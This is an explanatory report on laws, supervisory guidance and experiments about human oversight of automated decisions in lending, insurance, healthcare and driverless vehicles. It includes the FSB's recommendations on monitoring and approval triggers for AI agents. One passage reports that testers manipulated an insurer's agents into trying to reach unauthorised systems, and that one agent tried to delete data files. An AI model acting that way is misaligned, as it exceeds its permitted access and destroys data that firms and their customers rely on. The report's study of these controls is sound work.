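Two Dutch courts reached different conclusions about the same human reviewers at the ride-hailing company Uber. Drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud argued that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious patterns, and that two members of a specialist team had to agree before an account was closed. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, holding that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than "a purely symbolic act". In a companion case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the appeal court also applied Article 22 to automated deductions from drivers' earnings.

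The appeal ruling matters beyond ride-hailing because the court expected the company to prove that its review was real. A lender in the same position would need to show what its underwriters looked at and whether they could reach a different conclusion. Requiring two people to agree is weak evidence of real review if both rely on the same fraud flag.

The UK has since put a similar test into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count. These provisions took effect in February 2026. The Act also lets firms automate most significant decisions without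 one of the three grounds previously required under the GDPR, although strict limits remain where a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. In exchange, firms must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. For an ordinary loan, UK law therefore now relies more on review after the decision than on human involvement in making it.

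### Systems that people can override

Data protection law asks whether a person took part in a decision. The EU's AI Act starts earlier, with the design of the system. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to the task must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate to the risk:

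- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 in turn requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires anyone to approve each decision before it takes effect. A bank could automate every refusal and still comply if qualified staff monitored the system and could override it. The Act is stricter only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two people must generally confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it.

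The list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. It excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so Article 14 would not cover a model that wrongly freezes a customer's account for suspected fraud, although the GDPR might. Medical devices that contain AI are high-risk if an outside body must assess them before sale. Road vehicles fall largely outside the Act because the EU regulates them under separate safety laws. When the European Commission writes new rules under those laws, it must take the Act's oversight requirements into account.

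None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit and insurance, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until December 2027, an EU bank's main legal duty to involve a person in automated lending comes from the GDPR.

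### What financial supervisors recommend

At international level, financial supervisors have chosen guidance over binding rules. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its decisions are not binding. In June 2026 it issued a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, with 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. The tenth is to match human oversight to the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. The FSB considers oversight meaningful if the people responsible have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It does not list time among these conditions, but it recommends performance measures that reward careful review.

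The draft describes six common forms of oversight and leaves firms to choose among them.

| Form in the draft | What people do | The draft's example | Closest position in the workflow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision the AI makes | Approving a health insurance claim | Prior review |
| AI-in-the-loop | Supervise with the help of AI tools | Responding to automated alerts | Live monitoring |
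| Human-on-the-loop | Intervene periodically or only when necessary | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer seems frustrated | Live monitoring with an escalation trigger |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy to allow, set limits and manage the overall effect | Highly autonomous systems, such as AI agents | System-level review |
| Kill switch | Stop the AI or reduce what it can do | Disabling algorithmic trading | Live monitoring |
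| Contestability | Hear appeals and correct outcomes | A customer appeals a loan refusal they suspect of bias | Later review |

The draft's definition of "human on the loop" covers both a person who steps in at every low-confidence answer and one who checks once a month, so two firms could use the term for very different levels of oversight. The FSB recommends prior approval where accuracy matters more than speed. It expects firms to rely more on AI to help with monitoring as they adopt more AI systems.

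#### Approval thresholds for agents

For AI agents, the draft recommends defining which actions are forbidden and which need human approval, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the original task. It recommends stricter controls on payments, especially those made with customers' money. A firm might require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value. It might also deny the agent direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to make the transfer. The firm should keep records of the agent's transactions.

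The draft does not suggest a value for the threshold, but a firm could estimate one from the review condition in the cost model. Suppose that 0.5% of an agent's transfers are wrong, that a wrong transfer loses the whole amount, and that a reviewer catches 60% of the errors at a cost of $5 per check. Ignoring honest payments that the reviewer wrongly blocks, approval pays for itself on transfers above $5 ÷ (0.005 × 0.60), or about $1,670. If the reviewer catches only 30% of the errors, the threshold doubles to about $3,330. A firm would also need a cumulative limit, because with only a limit on single payments an agent could make ten transfers of $1,000 without anyone approving them.

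The draft also recommends recording the important steps between the instruction and the result. The record may include the agent's reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, and how it interpreted success. An underwriter could then see that an agent had drafted a refusal after misreading a payslip. The FSB suggests watching for agents that open more customer records than their task requires, which nobody would notice from the finished output.

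#### Checking the reviewers

In a draft, the FSB recommends that firms examine the reviewers' decisions as well as the AI's. They should investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, which the draft calls rubber-stamping, and overrides that suggest a widespread fault in the agent. Staff who monitor a system after launch should not have helped to design it, so that they are more objective.

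This advice goes further than most laws, but approval patterns are weak evidence by themselves. As the lender example showed, a good reviewer and a poor one can have almost the same override rate. To tell them apart, a firm would also have to plant known errors or compare a sample of approved cases with what later happened.

#### What changed in the final version

The FSB published the final practices on 15 October 2026. *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (Turner, 2026) reports that the 12 practices remain voluntary and that firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and risk exposure. According to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (Reuters, 2026), the final text calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. The draft had offered approval checkpoints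 as one of several possible steps.

The FSB also dropped a recommendation about how to manage agents. The draft had advised firms to adapt their human resources processes as their use of agents grew, treating agents as "synthetic employees". Firms can give an agent an identity, limited access and a record of its work, much as they do for new staff, but a manager can usually count on an employee to understand what an instruction is for and to be wary of an order that makes no sense. Reuters reports that the final text instead warns that an agent's reasoning differs from a person's, and that it may interpret its goal in an unexpected way. Turner describes a case in the report that supports this warning, in which testers could manipulate a large life insurer's agents into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

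The Taiwanese news report *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026) adds that the final text introduces a principle of "least agency", under which a firm gives an agent only the authority and access that its task requires. Like a payment limit, this reduces the harm an agent can do before anyone reviews its work. 葉 describes four levels of oversight in the final report, which match the first four rows of the table above. The practices are voluntary but may still carry weight. As 葉 notes, the FSB's members include 71 financial authorities and central banks in 25 jurisdictions, and the document is likely to shape what they expect of firms.

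### Refusals of treatment that only a clinician can make

Health insurance law in several US states is more specific about who must decide. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care for reasons based wholly or partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues of the case, may make that judgement. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

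This rule requires prior review to prevent wrongful refusals. An insurer can automate approvals and reserve its clinicians for refusals, as Medicare does in the WISeR pilot. A refusal then costs the insurer more than an approval, because it takes up a clinician's time. This may benefit patients even if clinicians rarely disagree with the software, since an insurer may approve a cheap treatment rather than pay for a review. The ban on delay is harder to apply. A tool that approves simple requests at once and queues the rest for a clinician arguably delays the queued requests, even though the law requires that review.

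Other states have passed similar laws with different tests:

- Texas, since September 2025, has barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, wholly or partly. They may still use software for administrative support and fraud detection.
- Maryland, since October 2025, has prohibited AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care.
- Nebraska, since January 2026, has prohibited insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a refusal on medical grounds. This leaves more room for software to influence the clinician.
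- Arizona, since July 2026, has required a medical director to review such refusals individually, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

Arizona's wording comes closest to addressing automation bias, since a medical director who signs whatever the software proposes is not using independent judgement. But an outsider can't easily tell from a signature whether the director used any. A regulator could compare the time spent on each file, or check whether the refusal letter mentions facts specific to the patient. None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. State insurance laws generally do not apply to employers that pay for their workers' care directly, a common arrangement in the United States, so they do not protect many insured workers.

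### Driverless vehicles

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without such monitoring, so a company cannot make up for unsafe software by promising that remote staff will be ready to brake. The government's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.

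The Act then divides vehicles according to whether they need a person inside. Some will have a "user-in-charge", who does not have to watch the road but must be able to take over within a set period when the car prompts them. That person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, because someone who is not watching the road cannot fairly be blamed for missing a hazard. Other vehicles need a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems during a journey. The Act thus relies on handover and system-level review, and a government authority can change, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, and announced in 2025 that it would bring forward small commercial pilots to spring 2026.

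California, where driverless taxis already operate, has more detailed rules on contact between people and cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies to have a communication link with their driverless cars so that they can track each car's location and condition and talk to its passengers. Regulations that the department proposed in 2025 and adopted in 2026 distinguish remote drivers, who control the vehicle, from remote assistants, who only give it information or advice. By Waymo's description, its remote staff are assistants.

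California's AB 1777 gives people outside the companies that run driverless cars a way to intervene. Since July 2026, companies have had to keep a dedicated telephone line open to emergency services and equip cars so that officers nearby can speak to remote staff. Emergency officials can also send an electronic message marking an area that cars must avoid, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. That is fast enough to keep cars away from a fire, but far too slow to stop a car from edging into a gap between patrol vehicles. Because there is no driver to ticket, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a car breaks a traffic law.

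The rules place people at very different points in the workflow.

| Rule | Review point | What makes the review count | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Involvement before the decision, or later review on request | Authority and competence to change the outcome, using all relevant data | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Mainly later review on request | Meaningful involvement, taking account of profiling | In force |
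| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Live monitoring, with power to override or stop | Competence, training, authority and support | From December 2027 for credit and insurance, August 2028 for products |
| FSB practices | The firm chooses, with approval triggers for agents | Ability, authority and incentive | Final but voluntary |
| California SB 1120 | Prior review of refusals on medical grounds | A competent, licensed clinician considers the individual case | In force |
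| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Handover and system-level review | Time for the user to take over, or a licensed operator | Full system planned for late 2027 |
| California vehicle rules | Remote contact and emergency intervention | Staff that officers can reach, and a two-minute limit for clearing an area | In force |

### Whether a duty to review does any good

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, challenged the whole approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion and others require meaningful human input. Green argues that they all rely on people to judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, but that research does not support the assumption that people can do this reliably.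 People defer to wrong advice, and when they do overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

If this is right, a duty to review can do harm even when everyone obeys it. A government agency can make an unreliable algorithm that should never have been used look acceptable by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the official is blamed despite having had little power over the algorithm, while the agency and the seller escape blame. Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review that justification before the agency used the algorithm.

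The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) finds that many common assumptions about people who monitor automated systems are too optimistic. For example, a person involved in the process may not notice an error, or may not feel free to overrule the system when they do. The Supervisor asks organisations to design the system, the reviewer's working conditions and the organisation around the task, and not to use the reviewer as a substitute for a sound system.

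#### Accountability at the top

Executives at the Bank of England and the FSB have suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than putting a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). The UK already has a legal basis for this approach. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators can act against a named executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Unlike the staff who review individual cases, an executive can decide how many reviewers to hire, what triggers escalation and whether to withdraw the system.

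The volume of transactions is a strong reason for regulators to prefer holding senior people accountable. 葉 cites the FSB's final report, which describes a large international bank that uses an AI agent system to monitor more than 80 million transaction signals a day. At one second per signal, reading them all would take about 2,800 people working eight-hour days. The system is also behind 75% of the bank's rules for preventing card fraud, and the bank's fraud losses in the first half of 2026 were more than 20% lower than a year earlier. The AI did not necessarily cause the fall, since fraudsters' methods and the bank's other defences may also have changed. At this volume, a supervisor might hold the people who approve the rules responsible rather than expect someone to approve each alert.

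The FSB draft does not aim to be prescriptive and leaves firms a good deal of flexibility. A bank that uses AI for both chatbots and payments has good reason to want different controls for each. But flexibility also lets a firm choose the cheapest form of oversight and call it proportionate. In July 2026 the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms through trade groups in Europe, Asia and the United States, welcomed the chance to comment on the draft and said it appreciated the FSB's leadership. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, accepted part of the case for using AI. In its reply, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, it commended the FSB for recognising that a firm can also create risk by not adopting AI, for example in monitoring fraud.

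Senior accountability can leave individual customers without a remedy. An executive may run a careful lending system that wrongly refuses one applicant in a hundred, and a regulator may find nothing to punish, but the refused applicant still needs someone to look at their payslip. Article 22 gives that applicant a claim of their own, regardless of whether the firm's overall error rate is acceptable. The FSB draft combines senior responsibility with appeals, and states that firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

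Green's criticism also weakens the case for some rules more than others. He studied government policies, where people often cannot take their business elsewhere, and his evidence mostly concerns people who receive an algorithm's advice and then decide. It therefore applies more to an underwriter who signs off a score than to a customer who appeals with a document the AI never saw. His criticism also does not defeat the case for SB 1120, which can discourage refusals by making them more expensive. The Amsterdam appeal court showed that judges can reject a symbolic review, though the drivers in that case waited more than two years for the ruling.

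His demand for evidence is harder to meet. The laws in the table set conditions for the reviewer's qualifications, powers or access to information, but none sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The FSB comes closest by asking firms to assess whether their overseers are effective, but it lets firms choose the method and start using the AI before they know the result.

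## Experiments with loan officers and bank advisers

A bank can test whether its staff improve on a model by randomly assigning cases to different arrangements, such as the model alone or staff working with the model. If the groups of cases are large enough and otherwise alike, a later difference in defaults or profits is due to the arrangement. Researchers have run a number of such experiments on lending and financial advice, and five of them show how much the results can differ. In two, human judgement improved on the model's results. In a third, a machine did better than the people it replaced. In a fourth, professionals failed to correct a discriminatory AI. In the fifth, bankers' involvement barely changed the accuracy of AI advice but made customers more willing to follow it.

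### A machine in place of the underwriter

The largest experiment took place at a US car-loan company that buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. From 2013, the company randomly assigned each application to a human underwriter or an automated system. About two million applications led to around 140,000 loans. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that the automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

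Both figures are relative. In an earlier presentation of the study, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) reported that the company made a 26.4% profit on the money it invested in loans underwritten by humans, and 2.7 percentage points more on loans underwritten by the machine. The machine's loans had a default rate 1.6 points lower, in a market where more than a fifth of borrowers defaulted. They also carried interest rates 0.44 points higher, so some of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more, and a borrower who could repay either loan was better off with a human underwriter.

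The machine was simple by today's standards. It put risk factors such as credit score and income into a regression equation, as Jansen and colleagues explain in an online appendix. The human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted applications into risk tiers, and charged each tier its own rate.

The underwriters and the machine did about equally well on safe, simple loans. On riskier and more complex ones, the underwriters' results fell sharply while the machine's stayed fairly stable. Jansen and colleagues measured complexity by how far off a forecast of default was likely to be. Their finding casts doubt on the common proposal to automate the easy cases and send the hard ones to people.

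Their two explanations are that people struggle to weigh many risk factors at once and that an underwriter's interests can differ from the employer's. The company restricted high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, and charged them a higher interest rate. Underwriters were bidding against other lenders for each loan, so they had a reason to favour risky borrowers just under the limit, to whom they could still offer a competitive rate, and their loans did cluster there. Among loans just below the limit, the machine's were 8 points less likely to default within three years, and the profit gap widened to 7.5 points.

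Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, noted that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. Indarte added that complex loans may be easier to manipulate, in which case the underwriters' poor results on them could reflect their incentives more than their ability. The data also leave out rejected applicants, so nobody can directly check that the two groups of applications were alike or count the good borrowers each side turned away.

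Most of the loans had not reached the end of their term when the data stopped, so the researchers estimated the remaining payments. The profit gap was almost the same, at 2.5 points, among the roughly 19,000 loans that had reached the end of their term. A more important limitation for studying oversight is that no underwriter saw the machine's answer. The experiment tested replacing underwriters with the machine, and they might have done better or worse reviewing its decisions.

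### Letting lenders correct a score

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested something closer to review. The 428 lenders they studied were companies that supply goods to other businesses and let them pay later. All used Credit2B, a platform where a neural network produced a credit score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. At the end of November 2018, half of the lenders, chosen at random, received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit, with instructions to use it to add their "expertise and private information". Neither group knew it was part of an experiment.

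Lenders with the slider moved 18% further from the recommendations than the control group did. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, their reduction in late payments was 13% larger than the control group's. Their customers' credit scores from a separate agency also improved by two to three points more, on a 100-point scale.

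Nearly all of this gain came from private firms that had no public accounts and no presence on social media. For better-documented customers, the slider made no detectable difference. Suppliers may know things about an obscure firm that are missing from a database, because they visit its premises, see its orders and talk to its staff. For example, one customer had assured a supplier that it would eventually pay, because the supplier had been "cool enough" to offer generous terms from the start.

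When many suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider made payment performance worse. But sales orders for the lenders who had it grew by 68% more than the control group's. These lenders may have knowingly accepted bad risks to win business. Those decisions would look like mistakes if judged only on late payment, which is all the model was trained to predict.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and any late payment counted as a default. The platform did not save the slider settings, so Costello and colleagues inferred them from the amounts lent. They had not registered their comparisons between types of customer in advance, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. Many lenders in the control group could also depart somewhat from the recommendations, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. A supplier who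 has dealt with a customer for years also knows far more than a bank employee who opens a stranger's application.

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, studied people who evaluated loan applications together with an algorithm. The experiment's four conditions varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those of people alone or the algorithm alone, though the size of the gain varied by condition.

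Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate, and that the gain came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. They did this best when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with its reasons, such as a refusal shown alongside a steady income and a clean repayment record. Showing the reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it helped them choose when to disagree. They turned away fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

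Disagreeing with the model too often made evaluators' decisions worse. If a model is right in 90 cases out of 100, an evaluator who overrides 20 of the 100 at random will correct about two errors and create about 18. Another evaluator, who overrides only the five cases in which the reasons look contradictory, might correct four errors and create one.

Wang and colleagues also found that evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more when their way of deciding differed more from the algorithm's, but they did not add more value. A lender therefore gains little from hiring reviewers who simply decide differently from the model. Reviewers need some sign of which cases the model has got wrong.

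### Professionals who knew that the AI discriminated

Human reviewers may be expected to prevent unfair decisions as well as bad loans. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals prevent unfair decisions. The researchers recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources.

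The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, they received a small loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. In the other, they added up numbers for five minutes. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, knowing only their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Bankers earned money according to how much a chosen applicant had repaid, and personnel staff according to how many sums the applicant had solved.

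The same team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the three randomly assigned groups. The first group (460 people) had no AI. The second (474 people) had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third (477 people) had a "generic" AI that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

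The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and followed neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than the automation bias one might have expected.

The advice still changed the outcome. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. Advice can produce discrimination even when most people mostly ignore it, if its bias is always in the same direction.

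The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. This may help explain why the warning had so little effect. A banker can recognise that a recommendation is discriminatory and still follow it because they believe it is good for the bank. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and said they rarely learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

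Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are. The experiment was also much simpler than real lending. Participants could not ask for a document or phone an applicant, and they earned nothing extra for being fair. Most would have made more money by always following the AI, but this result may overstate the AI's quality because the researchers had trained the models on the same 528 applicants and did not test them on a separate group.

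### When a banker has the final say

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, followed AI advice through to the customer. They worked with a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in other people's personal loans. The experiment used past loans with known outcomes and a neural network that predicted defaults correctly 73% of the time.

In the first stage, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, once before and once after they saw the AI's risk rating. They did not see whether the AI recommended investing, so they could not copy its answer. Seeing the rating moved their assessments closer to the AI's, but their final recommendations still differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. Their accuracy was three percentage points lower than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance.

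Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so every override either corrected an error or created one. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the bankers corrected 13 or 14 errors in every 100 recommendations and created 16 or 17. A manager who saw only the 30% override rate might conclude that the bankers were greatly improving the decisions.

In the second stage, 130 customers at two branches decided whether to invest money from the researchers in ten loans. They then received advice and decided again. The researchers randomly split them into three groups, which were told that the advice came from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker. The last two groups received the same advice, but the third did not know that an AI had contributed to it.

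Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when they knew that a banker had worked on it with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. The effect was 21.3 points for riskier loans and was not statistically significant for safer ones. The researchers adjusted for differences between the AI's and the bankers' advice on some loans. For the four loans with identical advice, customers followed it in 79% of decisions when a banker had been involved, compared with 68% when the AI had worked alone. Customers who thought that the advice came only from a banker followed it about as often as those who knew that the banker had worked with the AI.

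In an online experiment, 87 people received identical advice and were told it was right about 70% of the time. They again followed it more when a banker had been involved, though the raw gap was smaller (71% against 65%). Yang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust, since participants had no reason to think the banker made the advice more accurate.

This trust benefited the bank's customers, whose estimated payoffs were 45% higher with the banker's involvement because the advice was right for seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could hurt customers if the AI were unreliable. Customers can also catch errors by questioning a recommendation, but they may question it less once a banker has approved it. Adding a person who corrects few errors could therefore leave more errors uncorrected.

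### Why discretion helped in some studies and hurt in others

The table compares what people in each experiment had to work with.

| Study | Information the person had | What they saw of the model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jansen and colleagues | The loan application, with pricing guidelines | Nothing | Lower profits and more defaults than the machine |
| Costello and colleagues | Their own dealings with the customer | A score and a recommended limit | Fewer late payments, mainly among obscure firms |
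| Wang and colleagues | Limited or rich information, at random | A recommendation, with or without reasons | Better decisions than people or algorithm alone |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Six facts about each applicant | A grade for each fact and an overall grade | Discrimination by the generic AI persisted |
| Yang and colleagues | The same seven facts as the AI | A risk rating | Similar accuracy, but customers followed the advice more |

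People did worst on the complex car loans, where default was hard to predict, yet they added most for obscure business customers, about whom the model also had little information. These findings seem to conflict, but what else the person knew probably explains the difference. A supplier could draw on years of contact with a firm, while a car-loan underwriter mostly had the application. When a case is hard because the file contains little information, a person with another source can help, but one without it will probably struggle too.

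Operating records from a Chinese small-business lender fit this explanation. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that loan officers added more to profits when decisions drew on more soft information, such as impressions of a borrower that are hard to enter in a database.

Bad incentives can outweigh the advantage of having more information. The suppliers probably knew their contested customers well, but they also wanted the sales. The car-loan underwriters earned money on each contract. Good incentives are not enough by themselves. Yang and colleagues paid bankers €10 for each correct recommendation among two drawn at random, but the bankers had no information that the AI lacked, and they did no better than it did.

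Explanations can help people find errors without giving them a reason to object to unfairness. Seeing the model's reasons helped Wang and colleagues' evaluators, but it did not stop the professionals in the European study from discriminating, even though they could see that the generic AI gave women a lower grade for being women. The difference may be that reviewers can recognise a contradiction as a sign of error, whereas the generic AI was consistent. To object to it, the professionals had to decide that gender should not count, even if using it might earn them more.

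Explanations also cannot expose every error. If a model has misread a payslip, its reasons for refusing the loan will still fit together.

### Which loan cases to send to a person

These results support sending a case to a human reviewer when the reviewer can get information the model did not have. For example, a self-employed applicant may have a new contract that is not yet reflected in their income. A reviewer without the time and authority to ask for the contract can only reassess the same data.

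A contradiction between a model's recommendation and its reasons is another good trigger for escalating a case to a human. It would catch refusals that an overall confidence score might miss, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it could keep good borrowers from being wrongly refused. But a lender would need to monitor how often evaluators override the model, since overrides become less useful when they are too frequent.

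High risk or complexity alone is a weaker reason to escalate a case. A risky loan has more at stake, which raises the value of review in the review condition, but the reviewer's catch rate may be lower for these loans, so a lender should measure it separately for each type of case. If its underwriters do worse than the model on complex files even with good incentives, the lender may do better to refuse or reduce those loans, or to collect more information before anyone decides.

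Lenders should also examine decisions near their own thresholds. Researchers could see the cluster of car loans just below 125% only by comparing thousands of decisions. Each loan complied with the guidelines, so a manager checking them one at a time would have had little reason to object. An escalation trigger can create the same problem. If every loan above $20,000 goes to a senior underwriter, junior staff paid per contract have a reason to steer applicants towards $19,900.

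Detecting discrimination also requires comparing many cases. A banker who picks the man from a single pair of applicants may have a good reason, and only the pattern of choices can reveal a bias. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and examining overrides for bias, because people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. A lender can also remove gender and nationality from the model, as the researchers did, though this lowered the accuracy of their banking model from 92% to 85%. Other facts in the file can still indicate an applicant's gender or nationality, so the lender would still need to check the outcomes.

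### What the experiments leave open about agents

In all five experiments, the model produced a score, a rating or a decision from a fixed set of facts. None of the models collected documents, wrote to an employer or moved money. The experiments therefore did not test whether an underwriter would notice an agent's mistake in the third of 20 steps, or whether a record of those steps would help the underwriter find it.

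These experiments also provide little evidence about how attention holds up over time. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants made 12 choices, and the bankers in Germany spent about ten minutes on their ten loans. The car-loan experiment ran for years, but its underwriters were not reviewing a machine's output. An employee who approves an agent's work all day may behave quite differently after six months, especially if the agent is nearly always right.

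In these studies, a person who disagreed with the model could make a different decision. A reviewer who overrules an AI agent may also need to undo steps the agent has already taken. Judging the override only by whether the final loan decision was right would miss any harm those steps did.

A lender could test some of this by planting errors at different stages of an agent's work on copies of old applications. It could then randomly assign underwriters to see the final draft alone, the draft with a record of the agent's steps, or the draft with the original documents, and compare how many errors they found and how long they took. If the agent worked in a closed test system, the lender could also count the messages and payments that would have gone out before anyone stepped in.

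## Trials with doctors and radiologists

Medical researchers have already run trials like the one suggested for lenders, planting errors in an AI system's advice and measuring how badly those errors mislead professionals. Others have tested workflows in which an AI system interviews the patient before any doctor reads the case, or decides whether one or two radiologists will look at an X-ray. Clinicians can see different AI mistakes in each workflow, so results from one may not apply to another.

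### Checking the AI's advice case by case

In the most familiar arrangement, a doctor studies a case, consults an AI system if they wish and makes the diagnosis. In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested what happens when the AI is wrong, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources.

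Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received ChatGPT's suggestions without planted errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group a participant was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The average score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

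These averages cover all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the sound cases, the gap on the flawed ones was about 28 percentage points, and doctors still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of them. They were therefore not simply copying the AI. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The others could not have been misled by its suggestions, so the effect on those who did consult it was probably larger than the average.

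#### Is this automation bias?

The researchers Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor would presumably also do worse after reading a mistaken referral letter or listening to a mistaken colleague. Calling the effect automation bias implies that the doctors checked too little because the advice came from a machine.

The trial doesn't show whether the same wrong suggestions would have had as much effect under a colleague's name, because no group received them that way. Doctors with flawed advice lost the help that good advice would have given them, and some may also have abandoned a correct answer of their own. The trial can't separate these two effects within the 14-point difference because it had no group working without suggestions.

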